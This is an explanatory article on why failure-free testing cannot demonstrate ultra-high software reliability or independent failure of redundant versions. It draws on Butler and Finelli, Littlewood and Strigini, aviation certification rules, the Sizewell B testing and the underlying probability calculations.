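# Why testing cannot demonstrate ultra-high reliability or independent failure

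## The reliability figures and the terms of the argument

A system has ultra-high reliability if it fails less than once in ten million hours of operation. Engineers and regulators ask for this where one failure could kill many people, and the standard example is an airliner's flight controls. Civil aviation uses an even stricter figure of one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous operation. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no feasible amount of testing can show that software meets such figures. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

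Manufacturers who claim one failure in a billion hours rarely claim it for a single computer or program. The claim relies on redundancy, where several components do the same job and each may fail occasionally, but the system fails only when they fail together. Tests can give a reasonable estimate of how often each component fails. The billion-hour figure also depends on a premise about how often the components fail together, and the dispute is about what could support that premise.

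### Why a program that never wears out still fails at random

Hardware fails when it wears out, breaks or suffers an outside disturbance such as an electromagnetic field. Software doesn't fail in these ways. A program's faults are present at release and stay until somebody changes the code. Butler and Finelli accept that in this sense a program has no reliability, because it either conforms to its specification or it doesn't.

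The randomness in a program's failures comes from its inputs. A program in use receives inputs that nobody can list in advance, and a few of them may trigger a fault. Suppose a program divides by the difference between two sensor readings and crashes whenever the readings are exactly equal. The fault is permanent, but equal readings arrive by chance. A system's *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs it receives in real use. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the system fails on one input drawn from that profile, and the *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. *Failure-free testing* means running the system on inputs drawn from the profile and, if it never fails, using that result to compute an upper bound on its failure probability.

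One formula connects the two measures. Let $p$ be the probability of failure on demand and $K$ the number of inputs per hour. If $p$ stays constant, the chance of at least one failure in $t$ hours is

$$1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1-e^{-pKt},$$

which amounts to a failure rate of $pK$ per hour. The conversion is hard on fast systems. In Butler and Finelli's example a program takes in ten inputs a second and may fail with a probability of at most $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission. Its probability of failure on demand then has to be about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ or lower.

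Both measures depend on the operational profile as well as the program. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software, which was dependable in that rocket but failed catastrophically when engineers reused it in Ariane 5, where its assumptions about the operating environment no longer held.

Some practitioners reject the whole idea of a software failure rate. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that the probability of success is rarely the same each time a program runs, because programs have memory and their surroundings change. They describe a counter that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another of their programs mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without failure for 35,040 hours and then failed the next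 day. These are fair examples, but a program still has a definite probability of failure if everything that has happened since it started is treated as a single long input. Each test then has to be a whole run rather than one step of it. Butler and Finelli concede in a footnote that a changing $p$ would take even more testing to estimate, so if Daniels and Tudor are right, the tester's task is harder than the 1993 argument supposes.

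The counter also shows why a few tests reveal much less about software than about a bridge. Physical behaviour is mostly continuous, as the National Research Council notes, so an engineer can infer a great deal from a few sample points. A beam that holds ten tonnes and twelve tonnes will hold eleven, but a program that works at 65,534 and 65,535 may still fail at 65,536.

Butler and Finelli sort failure rates into three bands. The times in the last column are converted from these rates, assuming the system runs continuously.

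| Band | Failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Low reliability | more than $10^{-3}$ | less than six weeks |
| Moderate reliability | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-7}$ | six weeks to about 1,100 years |
| Ultra-high reliability | less than $10^{-7}$ | more than about 1,100 years |

### Redundant arrangements and the product rule

A *redundant system* has several components that do the same job and survives the failure of some of them. A one-of-two system fails only when both components fail on the same input. This arrangement suits a protective action that either component can trigger alone, such as shutting down a reactor. In a two-of-three system, a voter compares three outputs and passes on the one that at least two components agree on. The system fails when two or more components are wrong at once.

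The third component is worth adding because a failed component does not always stop producing output. Rushby observes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that malfunction and unintended function are often more serious than loss of function. If two flight computers send opposite commands to the rudder, there is no way to tell from the commands alone which is right, but a third computer can break the tie.

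Three identical units can protect against hardware wearing out, but not against a fault in a program, because all three copies contain it. Designers therefore use *design diversity*, building redundant components differently so that they do not share the same faults. For software, this usually means that separate teams each write their own program, called a *version*, from the same specification. *N-version programming* runs several versions in parallel and takes the majority output.

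The probability of *joint failure*, the failure of two or more components on the same input, is the number that matters for either arrangement. The *product rule* computes it by multiplying the components' own failure probabilities:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ fail}) = P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ fails}).$$

If each component fails on one input in a thousand, the rule gives a one-of-two system a failure probability of one in a million. A two-of-three system fails if any two of its components fail. There are three such pairs, so its failure probability is $3p^2-2p^3$, or about three in a million.

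The rule is valid only under *failure independence*, the condition that one component's failure on an input does not change the probability that another fails on it. Take a million inputs, on which components A and B fail a thousand times each. Under independence B is no more likely to fail where A fails than anywhere else, so about one of A's thousand failures is also a failure of B. Now suppose the true overlap is a hundred. The one-of-two system then fails a hundred times as often as the product rule predicts. The usual measure of such overlap is the *failure correlation (phi)*, the correlation coefficient between the pass/fail records of two components on the same inputs:

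$$\phi = \frac{p_{AB}-p_A\,p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}},$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the probability of joint failure. In the example phi is only about 0.1, a value that many fields would call weak.

An example from Butler and Finelli shows how much the multiplication rule raises estimated reliability. Three versions run once a second, and each fails on one input in a million. Any one of them alone would fail about every twelve days, which puts it in the band of low reliability. If the system takes a two-of-three vote and the versions' failure probabilities are multiplied as if independent, the estimated rate is $1.08 \times 10^{-8}$ failures per hour, or roughly one in ten thousand years. That estimate depends on the multiplication, since nobody has tested a system for that long. Butler and Finelli add that without independence, the same three versions could fail in a given hour with any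 probability from zero to about one in a hundred.

Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for hardware that breaks or wears out, provided that the units sit in separate chassis with separate power supplies, electrical isolation and shielding. Programming errors come from human reasoning, and physical separation does not prevent teams from making the same ones. A *common-cause failure* is a joint failure with a shared cause, such as an ambiguous specification that misleads every team. Versions can also fail together without a single identifiable cause, simply because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Theorists describe this with a *difficulty function*, which gives, for each input, the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Butler and Finelli warn in passing that having teams work independently does not guarantee that their errors will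 occur independently.

### Where one in a billion hours comes from

The aviation figure goes back to Concorde. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recounts the story in an appendix to its current guidance, advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the British aviation authority of the 1960s put the probability of a severe accident at around one per million flight hours and estimated roughly that a tenth of such accidents came from the aircraft's systems. That left $10^{-7}$ per hour for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved onerous, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

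$$10^{-6} \times \tfrac{1}{10} \div 100 = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour.}$$

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the European regulator's figure by the same division by a hundred. All the inputs are round numbers, and the hundred was chosen for convenience. The result is an allowance for one failure condition, such as the loss of all flight control, not for a component or a whole aircraft.

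The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the values since. The permitted probability per flight hour is on the order of $10^{-5}$ for a failure condition that would significantly reduce safety margins, $10^{-7}$ for a hazardous one, and $10^{-9}$ for a catastrophic one. The FAA issued the circular on 30 August 2024 with a revised rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in which it states that the values are not accident-rate goals and that a calculated $10^{-9}$ is not enough where experience indicates that the failure can occur.

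The FAA's rule on independence is stricter than the arithmetic requires. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, and any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent counts as a single failure. Two redundant channels with an unexplained link between them therefore count as one. The previous edition of the FAA's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), told applicants to assume further failures during the same flight unless their combination with the first was extremely improbable. The corresponding sentence in the 2024 edition tells applicants to consider further failures, without that exception.

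The applicant can argue for independence through partitioning, separation and isolation, together with a search for common causes of failure. The FAA's list of common causes includes fire, leaking fluids, lost power, and errors in requirements and design. This is an engineering argument about how failures could spread or coincide, and it does not include a count of joint failures in testing.

### Development rigour in place of a software failure rate

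The FAA concedes that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical. It instead accepts *development assurance*, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The severity of the possible failure determines how rigorous this work must be.

For software the accepted method is DO-178C, an industry document that replaced its 1992 version in December 2011, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). It sorts software into five levels, from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where an error has no effect on safety. The level determines which objectives for reviews, testing and traceability the developer has to meet. Daniels and Tudor quote the document's statement that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". They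 also quote its conclusion that the available methods for predicting software reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

The base document is still DO-178C. In a June 2026 status report, the FAA (2026) lists a supplement in preparation, DO-395, on commercial off-the-shelf and open-source software, and a new advisory circular to go with it.

So when an aircraft maker calculates $10^{-9}$ for a computerised function, the figure in effect covers only the hardware, and the software is judged by the quality of its development. This avoids claiming a measurement nobody can make, but it means that nobody has put a probability on a software fault, which can cause the same catastrophe. Other bodies want software reliability quantified. Daniels and Tudor report, with disapproval, that the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts statistical methods for software.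 The standard's top level corresponds to a dangerous failure rate between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$ per hour. The National Research Council asks developers to state the level of dependability they claim, preferably in figures.

Aviation regulators also disagree among themselves about diversity. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency will not accept development assurance as the only protection against an error that disables all flight controls, and it promotes dissimilar software, aviation's term for separately developed versions. It told industry that it requires independence but does not mandate dissimilar software. The FAA and the European agency were still trying to settle their difference when Daniels and Tudor wrote in 2022.

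### From spare hardware to AI models

Redundancy began as a defence against hardware that breaks or wears out, and for many years engineers multiplied the failure probabilities of isolated units without much controversy. From the late 1970s computer scientists applied the idea to software as N-version programming, hoping that separate teams would make different mistakes. Researchers disputed this in the 1980s, and Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment sharpened the dispute by finding more joint failures than independence allows. In 1993 Butler and Finelli asked instead whether any feasible test could establish independence at the failure rates that matter, while Littlewood and Strigini argued more broadly that nobody can confirm such rates for software at all. The question has returned with AI models. A developer who runs several models on the same task, or has one check another, can again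 argue that each errs at a known rate and that they will rarely err together, although the models may have been trained on much the same data.

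## How long it takes to test a single system

The 1993 argument begins with a single system and turns to redundancy later. The most direct evidence of a single system's reliability is failure-free testing, and a short probability calculation shows how much of it an ultra-high target requires.

### The bound from a run without failures

Suppose a system fails on each input with an unknown probability $p$ and passes $n$ independent tests. The chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. A large $p$ makes a clean run very unlikely, so the tester can reject every value of $p$ that would have made it less likely than some small threshold $\alpha$. In the derivation given by Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, the values that remain satisfy

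$$(1-p)^n \ge \alpha, \quad\text{so}\quad p \le 1-\alpha^{1/n} \le \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\ln(1/\alpha) = \ln 20$, which is almost exactly 3, so the upper bound on the failure probability after $n$ tests without a failure is about $3/n$. A thousand such tests therefore support a claim of at most three failures per thousand demands. For 99% confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$.

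The 95% describes the test procedure. A system worse than the bound would pass the whole series of tests at most one time in twenty. This does not mean that the tested system has a 95% chance of meeting the bound, because that chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

The same reasoning applies to running time. A system with a constant failure rate $\lambda$ survives $t$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, which gives a bound of $3/t$ failures per hour. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the same multiples of 3 and 4.6 to calculate how much failure-free operation the levels of the industrial standard IEC 61508 would require. The table below extends the calculation to the aviation figure. Its last column is for failure rates per hour and assumes one copy running day and night.

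| Target, per demand or per hour | Clean tests or hours for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence | 95% test of an hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4 months |
| $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3.4 years |
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years |
| $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 years |
| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years |
| $10^{-8}$ | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 years |
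| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 340,000 years |

It can still be reasonable to require $10^{-9}$. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of having such a failure in a thirty-year life. That estimate implies about a hundred million flying hours for the whole fleet, but the test in the last row needs thirty times as many.

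### Running many copies at once

Butler and Finelli made their case with life testing, the traditional way of measuring how long manufactured parts last. The tester runs $n$ copies, replaces each one that fails, and stops after $r$ failures. If the mean time to failure is $\mu$, the test lasts $\mu r/n$ hours on average. Their target is again a failure probability of at most $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission, so

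$$\mu = \frac{10}{-\ln(1-10^{-9})} \approx 10^{10} \text{ hours}.$$

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These tests are the shortest possible because they end at the first failure, but a single failure is poor evidence. Suppose the tester wants to tell the required system from one that fails ten times as often, and accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a good system. A test that ends at the first failure would then pass the bad system more than half the time. Cutting the risk of passing it to about 1% requires waiting for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. With ten copies, the test would take about 342,000 years. A product in wide service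 may well have 10,000 copies running at once, but people are already depending on it by then.

### The chance of another failure-free stretch

A regulator would rather know how likely this particular system is to go on working. Bayes' theorem gives an answer by combining an observer's prior belief about the failure rate $\lambda$ with the test result. Littlewood and Strigini apply it to a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failure, which happens with probability $e^{-\lambda t_0}$. Take an observer who has no idea how good the system is and treats every value of $\lambda$ as equally plausible. After the test this observer's belief about $\lambda$ has the density $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The chance of surviving another $t$ hours is the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over that density:

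$$R(t)=\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Setting $t=t_0$ gives a probability of one half. After a thousand failure-free hours, the observer should give the system an even chance of running another thousand hours without failure, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. The observer can give it an even chance of running another billion hours only after watching it run for a billion hours without failure.

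Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic, and statisticians have no agreed way to represent complete ignorance. Another common prior, with a density proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, raises the chance of a second failure-free stretch of $t_0$ hours from 50% to 71%. The choice of prior therefore matters somewhat, but not enough to close a gap of five or six orders of magnitude.

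What would close it is a prior that already favours the system. Littlewood and Strigini describe priors with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. It corresponds roughly to the belief of somebody who has already seen $a$ failures in $b$ hours. The survival formula becomes

$$R(t)=\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a.$$

They then ask what an observer must believe beforehand to conclude, after only a thousand failure-free hours, that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In two priors that lead to this conclusion, nearly all the confidence is there before the test. With $a=0.11$ and $b=837.2$, the chance was already 46%, so the thousand hours raised it by four percentage points. With $a=0.5$ and $b=332{,}333$, it rose from 49.9% to 50%.

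As a small exception, values of $a$ just above 0.1003, the lowest that can meet the requirement, allow a noticeably weaker prior. They describe an observer who thinks the system will either fail almost at once or last for a very long time, and who therefore learns a lot from the first few hours. Conservative Bayesian methods use a related belief, that a program may contain no faults, but the grounds for that belief must come from outside the test.

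### Extrapolating from the faults already fixed

The calculations so far don't include what developers learn while debugging, which *reliability growth models* are meant to use. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the fault, and run it again. They fit a curve to the improving record of failures and use it to estimate the latest version's reliability without testing that version for long.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data that Nagel and Skrivan had collected for NASA in 1982. One of their programs, A1, went through six rounds of repair, and its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077. A straight line fits the logarithms fairly well:

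$$\ln p_k = 0.2358-1.415\,k,$$

where $k$ is the number of the fault. Each repair divides the failure probability by about four. At ten inputs a second, the ten-hour target again means a failure probability of $2.8\times10^{-15}$ per input. On the fitted line, fault 24 is the first to fall below that figure, so the developers have to find and remove 23 faults. Fault 23 shows itself about once in $10^{14}$ inputs. At a tenth of a second per input, the testers would wait about 340,000 years for that one fault to appear. The corresponding waits for the other five programs in the data range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

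These waiting times hold only if the line continues past the measurements, which is an optimistic assumption. The measurements stop near $10^{-3}$, and the extrapolation covers more than eleven further powers of ten. At the sixth point, the measured value is already three times the value on the line.

Littlewood and Strigini found that debugging yields less and less as it goes on. For one command-and-control system, reaching a mean time to failure of 289 seconds took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching 1,054 seconds took 70 times that long. Returns diminish because faults differ enormously in how often they cause trouble. Frequent ones show up early, and the rest are harder to find and less worth finding. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reprints Adams's 1984 figures for large IBM systems, where about a third of the faults would each appear only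 once in 5,000 years of running. A program with a thousand such faults would fail every five years on average, and removing any one of them would hardly change this.

Repairs can also make a program worse. Most growth models assume that each repair succeeds, or at least that setbacks average out, but a bad repair may introduce a fault far more dangerous than the one it removed. Littlewood considers this the most serious objection to using the models for safety-critical software, whatever the reliability target. His cautious alternative is to treat the program as new after each repair and count only the failure-free running since then, so the table of clean tests applies again.

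### Testing faster than real time

A tester who can't wait may try to speed up the test. If a mission lasts $t$ hours, the system takes in $K$ inputs per hour, and each input takes $R$ hours to test, then the expected wait for one failure is

$$D \approx \frac{R\,K\,t}{P},$$

where $P$ is the failure probability allowed for the mission. The number of inputs matters because they all share the allowance. A system with few inputs per mission may fail on each of them with a higher probability, and a higher probability takes fewer tests to check. Butler and Finelli computed the wait for the same ten-hour target, with each input taking a tenth of a second to test.

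| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a second | 114,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli concede that testers can confirm ultra-high reliability for a system that acts rarely and runs quickly, but they object that real-time control systems don't fit this description.

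The aircraft determines how often its flight-control computer takes in data, which is at least ten times a second, and the tester cannot lower that rate. Systems that take in data less often usually do more work on each input, so each input takes longer to test. Checking an answer may also take longer than producing it. Even for a system with one input a minute, tested a thousand times faster than real time, program A1's growth curve implies a 42-year wait for the last fault.

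Computing has become much cheaper since 1993. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, reports running 320 tests a second on each processor core for a control algorithm already in service, with most of the time spent checking the answers. At that speed, one core needs about four hours to run the 4.6 million tests that support a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ per input at 99% confidence. Some programs are small enough to test on every possible input, which makes statistics unnecessary. A program whose input is three 8-bit numbers and three yes/no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, and a 32-core machine can try them all within a day. Ashmore is less optimistic about real-time software, where the equivalent test would take 4.6 million hours.

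According to the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, May and Chen have proposed getting round even that limit by running many copies of the software in parallel on simulated hardware. Bounding the flight-control example at 95% confidence takes about $10^{15}$ inputs, which 100,000 cores working at Ashmore's speed would get through in roughly a year.

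But such a test would examine the program in a simulated world. Suppose the simulator never generates some situation that occurs once in a hundred million hours of real flight, and the program mishandles it. That fault alone would cause failures at a hundred times the permitted rate, and no number of simulated hours would expose it. Cheap computing can shorten the wait, but the result still depends on how accurately the simulator represents extremely rare events.

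### What all these figures assume

Every figure above assumes that the test inputs come from the operational profile, that the tester recognises every failure, and that the system stays unchanged. The formula also treats the tests as independent of one another.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs in the test and in later use must be identical, not merely similar. In one of their examples, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, where it no longer does its critical job. The operating history contains no such combination. If the combination occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will occasionally fail, even though the old and new inputs match in every other respect. In another example, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly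 after the assessors switched on a jammer.

Recognising failures requires an *oracle*, a way to decide whether each output is correct. An oracle that misses half of all failures at random doubles the bound, from $3/n$ to $6/n$. If it misses one kind of failure every time, the test puts no bound on how often that kind occurs.

A case from the nuclear operator EDF Energy illustrates why the system has to stay unchanged during testing. Kuball (2024), in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*, describes tests of a device that should raise an alarm when a strain reading changes by more than 60 units in seven seconds. The engineers ran more than 3,000 tests of about a minute each, and the device missed some changes just beyond the threshold because it rounded its time setting down to the nearest five seconds, which the documentation didn't mention. The engineers changed the configuration and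 ran a new set of tests with no failures. They could not add the earlier passes to the new ones, because the earlier passes came from a device with different settings.

The assumption that tests are independent is easy to overlook. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the outcome of one test depend on the previous one. In the extreme case, all the tests succeed or fail together, so a long series provides no more evidence than a single test. A system with a failure probability slightly above $10^{-4}$ then passes any number of tests with probability nearly 0.9999.

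Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who thinks there is only a 5% chance that test outcomes are positively correlated, and they compute the lowest confidence compatible with the assessor's beliefs. As tests without failures accumulate, that confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. A very long run of successes starts to look like evidence that the tests are too easy or that the oracle is missing failures. This is a worst case, and the decline disappears if the assessor can rule out positive correlation.

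### Sizewell B and the case for modest claims

Many safety systems have targets far less strict than $10^{-9}$. Ashmore argues that even a rough figure for software's failure rate is useful, because engineers who enter an implausibly low one in a risk calculation will spend their effort on the wrong parts of the system. The best-known attempt to establish such a figure was for Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in the east of England.

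Sizewell B has two systems for shutting down its reactor in an emergency. During their development, a minister told Parliament that the computer-based primary system would protect against all faults and a non-computerised secondary system against the more likely ones (Hansard, 1989). The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code but suits statistical testing unusually well. Bishop and Povyakalo explain that operators normally reset a protection system after each shutdown, so every demand starts from the same state and one test does not affect the next. If the response doesn't depend on how long the system has been waiting, testers can also leave out the waiting time between demands. The oracle, which decides whether a test has passed, is simple too, because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. The hard part is building the operational profile, because engineers have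 to work out which events could call on the system, how often each occurs, and how temperature, pressure and coolant flow would change.

According to Littlewood, the original target for the primary system was a probability of failure on demand of $10^{-4}$. Experts weighed the development process, the tests and an analysis of the code, and agreed that the evidence supported only $10^{-3}$. A re-examination of the safety case for the whole plant then found that $10^{-3}$ was enough.

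Published accounts of the testing disagree. Littlewood writes that the system was tested on 46,000 demands, the number needed for $10^{-4}$ at 99% confidence, but also that the tests were not statistically representative and so could not support a direct claim. He may have two campaigns in mind, since he mentions elsewhere that statistical testing was done after licensing. Bishop and Povyakalo report 5,000 simulated demands on the final version, in support of $10^{-3}$ at 99% confidence. Salako and Zhao assign the $10^{-4}$ target to the hardwired secondary system and $10^{-3}$ to the software. The 5,000 figure fits the $10^{-3}$ claim that the plant ended up relying on, but the case is weaker evidence for $10^{-4}$ than its reputation suggests.

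*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives a $10^{-4}$ probability of failure on demand as the best figure that anyone can justifiably claim for a computer-based safety system with current techniques. It puts the test for that figure at about 50,000 demands without failure. According to the University of Bristol, EDF planned 50,000 test demands for the final software of the protection system at the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station.

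Claims about smaller devices are usually weaker. In one of Kuball's examples, EDF Energy tested relays that protect the motors of a reactor's gas circulators and showed with high confidence that they fail on fewer than one demand in a hundred. The tests cost £50,000 to £70,000 and took about two years, partly because of the pandemic. At 99% confidence, the formula requires only about 460 tests without a failure for such a claim, so most of the effort evidently goes into designing realistic tests and analysing them.

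When demands are rare, a claim of $10^{-4}$ per demand implies a much lower failure rate per hour. If a reactor needed its protection system once a year, the system would miss one shutdown in 10,000 years on average, or about $10^{-8}$ per hour, which is within the ultra-high band. Most of that figure comes from the rarity of emergencies, which engineers have to establish separately from the software test. A flight-control computer handles at least ten inputs every second, so the same 50,000 tests would cover less than an hour and a half of its normal operation.

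## Testing redundant systems for joint failure

Nobody can run a flight-control program for three billion hours, but a manufacturer can test several redundant components for far less time and calculate the reliability of the whole system from the results. Butler and Finelli worked through this approach for three versions under a majority vote. They had already presented the argument at a software conference in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), adapting its central step from a 1988 NASA report by Miller.

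### The range that a majority vote allows

Let $E_i$ be the event that version $i$ fails on a given execution. The voted system fails when at least two versions fail. Adding up the three pairs counts a triple failure three times, so the formula takes two of them away again:

$$P_{\text{sys}} = P(E_1 \wedge E_2)+P(E_1 \wedge E_3)+P(E_2 \wedge E_3)-2P(E_1 \wedge E_2 \wedge E_3).$$

This is true however the versions are related. In Butler and Finelli's example, the versions run once a second and each fails on one execution in a million. The product rule then reduces the formula to about $3p^2$, which gives the figure of $1.08\times10^{-8}$ per hour.

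Without independence, their range runs from zero up to $3p\times3{,}600\approx 0.011$, the approximate probability that any of the three versions fails during the hour.

A vote can't actually do that badly, because every system failure uses up at least two version failures. The three versions together produce $3p$ failures per execution on average, so

$$2P_{\text{sys}} \le 3p, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad P_{\text{sys}} \le 1.5p.$$

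The versions reach this limit if they fail only in pairs, with each pair failing on a fraction $p/2$ of the inputs. In the example the limit is $5.4\times10^{-3}$ per hour, which is half of Butler and Finelli's figure but still 500,000 times the product-rule estimate. It is also higher than the $3.6\times10^{-3}$ for a single version, so a voting system can in principle be less reliable than any of its versions.

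### The part that testing has to reach

Miller's step separates what the product rule covers from what it leaves out. Any joint probability equals the product plus a correction:

$$P(E_1 \wedge E_2) = P(E_1)P(E_2) + \big[P(E_1 \wedge E_2)-P(E_1)P(E_2)\big].$$

If all three versions have the same failure probability $p$, substituting this into the formula for the vote gives

$$P_{\text{sys}} = \underbrace{3p^2-2p^3}_{\text{product part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i<j}\big[P(E_i \wedge E_j)-p^2\big] - 2\big[P(E_1 \wedge E_2 \wedge E_3)-p^3\big]}_{\text{interaction part}}.$$

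A tester can estimate the product part with a moderate amount of work. Three million executions of each version without a failure are enough to bound $p$ at one in a million, and they take five weeks at one per second. The interaction part is zero if the versions fail independently. Anyone who quotes the product part as the system's failure probability is claiming that the interaction part is negligible.

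The vote fails whenever two versions fail together, so the joint failure probability of each pair is at most $P_{\text{sys}}$. If the system may fail with a probability of $10^{-9}$ in an hour and executes once a second, no pair may fail together on more than about $2.8\times10^{-13}$ of the executions. By the $3/n$ bound for clean tests, showing this takes about $10^{13}$ executions without a joint failure, or three billion hours. Running the versions side by side and watching for joint failures is the same as testing the voted system, so it takes as long as testing any other system with the same target.

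Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion about measuring dependence directly. They also consider using an estimate from earlier projects that kept dependence low. For an observer with no prior knowledge, their rule gives a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ that the next project succeeds after $n$ successes in a row. Ten successes still leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next pair of versions is an exception, so such a record does little to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

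Butler and Finelli acknowledge that there may be a way to show that $P_{\text{sys}}$ is small without measuring every pairwise term. Somebody might find a formula that gives $P_{\text{sys}}$ in terms of quantities that moderate testing can measure. The pairwise terms would have to drop out of this formula or appear only multiplied by other small numbers. Butler and Finelli consider this very unlikely, but they recommend looking for such a formula rather than running more experiments.

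A mathematical model of joint failure has to specify how the interaction part of the joint failure probability depends on something measurable, such as the versions' own failure rates. The product rule sets the interaction part to zero. A rival model would need a different function and a justification for it. Programming errors happen in people's minds, so Butler and Finelli see little hope of deriving the function from fundamental laws. Experiments can check the function at low and moderate reliability, but checking it in the ultra-high range would mean building many sets of versions and testing each set for more than 100,000 years. That is far more work than testing the one system the model was supposed to help assess.

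### A century without a joint failure

Seeing no joint failures in even the longest feasible test does not show that versions fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of three versions fails with a probability of $10^{-5}$ per hour. The product rule puts the system's failure probability at $3\times10^{-10}$, but the versions actually fail together at a rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour.

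A hundred-year test of this system covers about 877,000 hours. The expected number of joint failures in that time is 0.09, so there is a 92% chance of seeing none. The versions fail individually about 26 times. If no two of these failures occur on the same input, the tester may conclude that the versions fail independently, even though the true rate of joint failure is more than 300 times the estimate that assumes independence. Only about one failure in 300 is joint, so 26 failures are unlikely to include one.

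By the $3/n$ bound, the century of testing supports a claim of no more than about $3.4\times10^{-6}$ joint failures per hour. A tester who claims $3\times10^{-10}$ relies on the assumption of independence for the remaining factor of 11,000.

The same thing can happen in a short test of less reliable versions. Butler and Finelli also consider versions that fail at $10^{-4}$ per hour, with joint failures at $10^{-5}$. One year of testing again has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. The product rule then gives a system failure rate of $3\times10^{-8}$ per hour, which would count as ultra-high reliability, when the actual rate is $10^{-5}$.

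A joint failure in the century-long test would also be much stronger evidence than the absence of one. If the versions were independent, the probability of no joint failure would be 99.97%, compared with 92% at the true rate. A century without one therefore raises the odds in favour of independence, against this particular alternative, by a factor of only 1.09. A single joint failure would lower them by a factor of about 300.

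Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can show that a model of joint failure is wrong but can never show that it is right for ultra-reliable software. A test produces evidence about overlap only if the versions fail together often enough to observe, and a voted system that fails that often isn't ultra-reliable. Even if each version fails at an observable rate, a test of an ultra-reliable system ends with no joint failures and provides almost no evidence about independence. In a footnote, Butler and Finelli make an exception for a "Smithsonian" experiment that runs for centuries.

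This also limits what critics of independence can conclude. A few experiments in which unreliable versions failed together are enough to refute the general claim that separate development makes versions fail independently. But those experiments don't measure how much the failures of two highly reliable versions overlap, which might be more or less than the experiments found.

### Why a weak correlation is already too much

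A defender of redundancy might reply that nobody needs perfect independence and that a very weak dependence should do little harm. Rearranging the definition of the failure correlation (phi) for two components with the same failure probability gives

$$p_{AB} = p^2+\phi\,p(1-p).$$

The first term shrinks with the square of $p$ and the second only in proportion to $p$, so for reliable components the second term is larger even at very small values of $\phi$. The table uses $p=10^{-4}$, for which the product rule gives a joint failure probability of $10^{-8}$.

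| Failure correlation (phi) | Probability of joint failure | Multiple of the product-rule figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0\times10^{-8}$ | 1 |
| 0.0001 | $2.0\times10^{-8}$ | 2 |
| 0.001 | $1.1\times10^{-7}$ | 11 |
| 0.01 | $1.0\times10^{-6}$ | 101 |
| 0.1 | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ | 1,001 |

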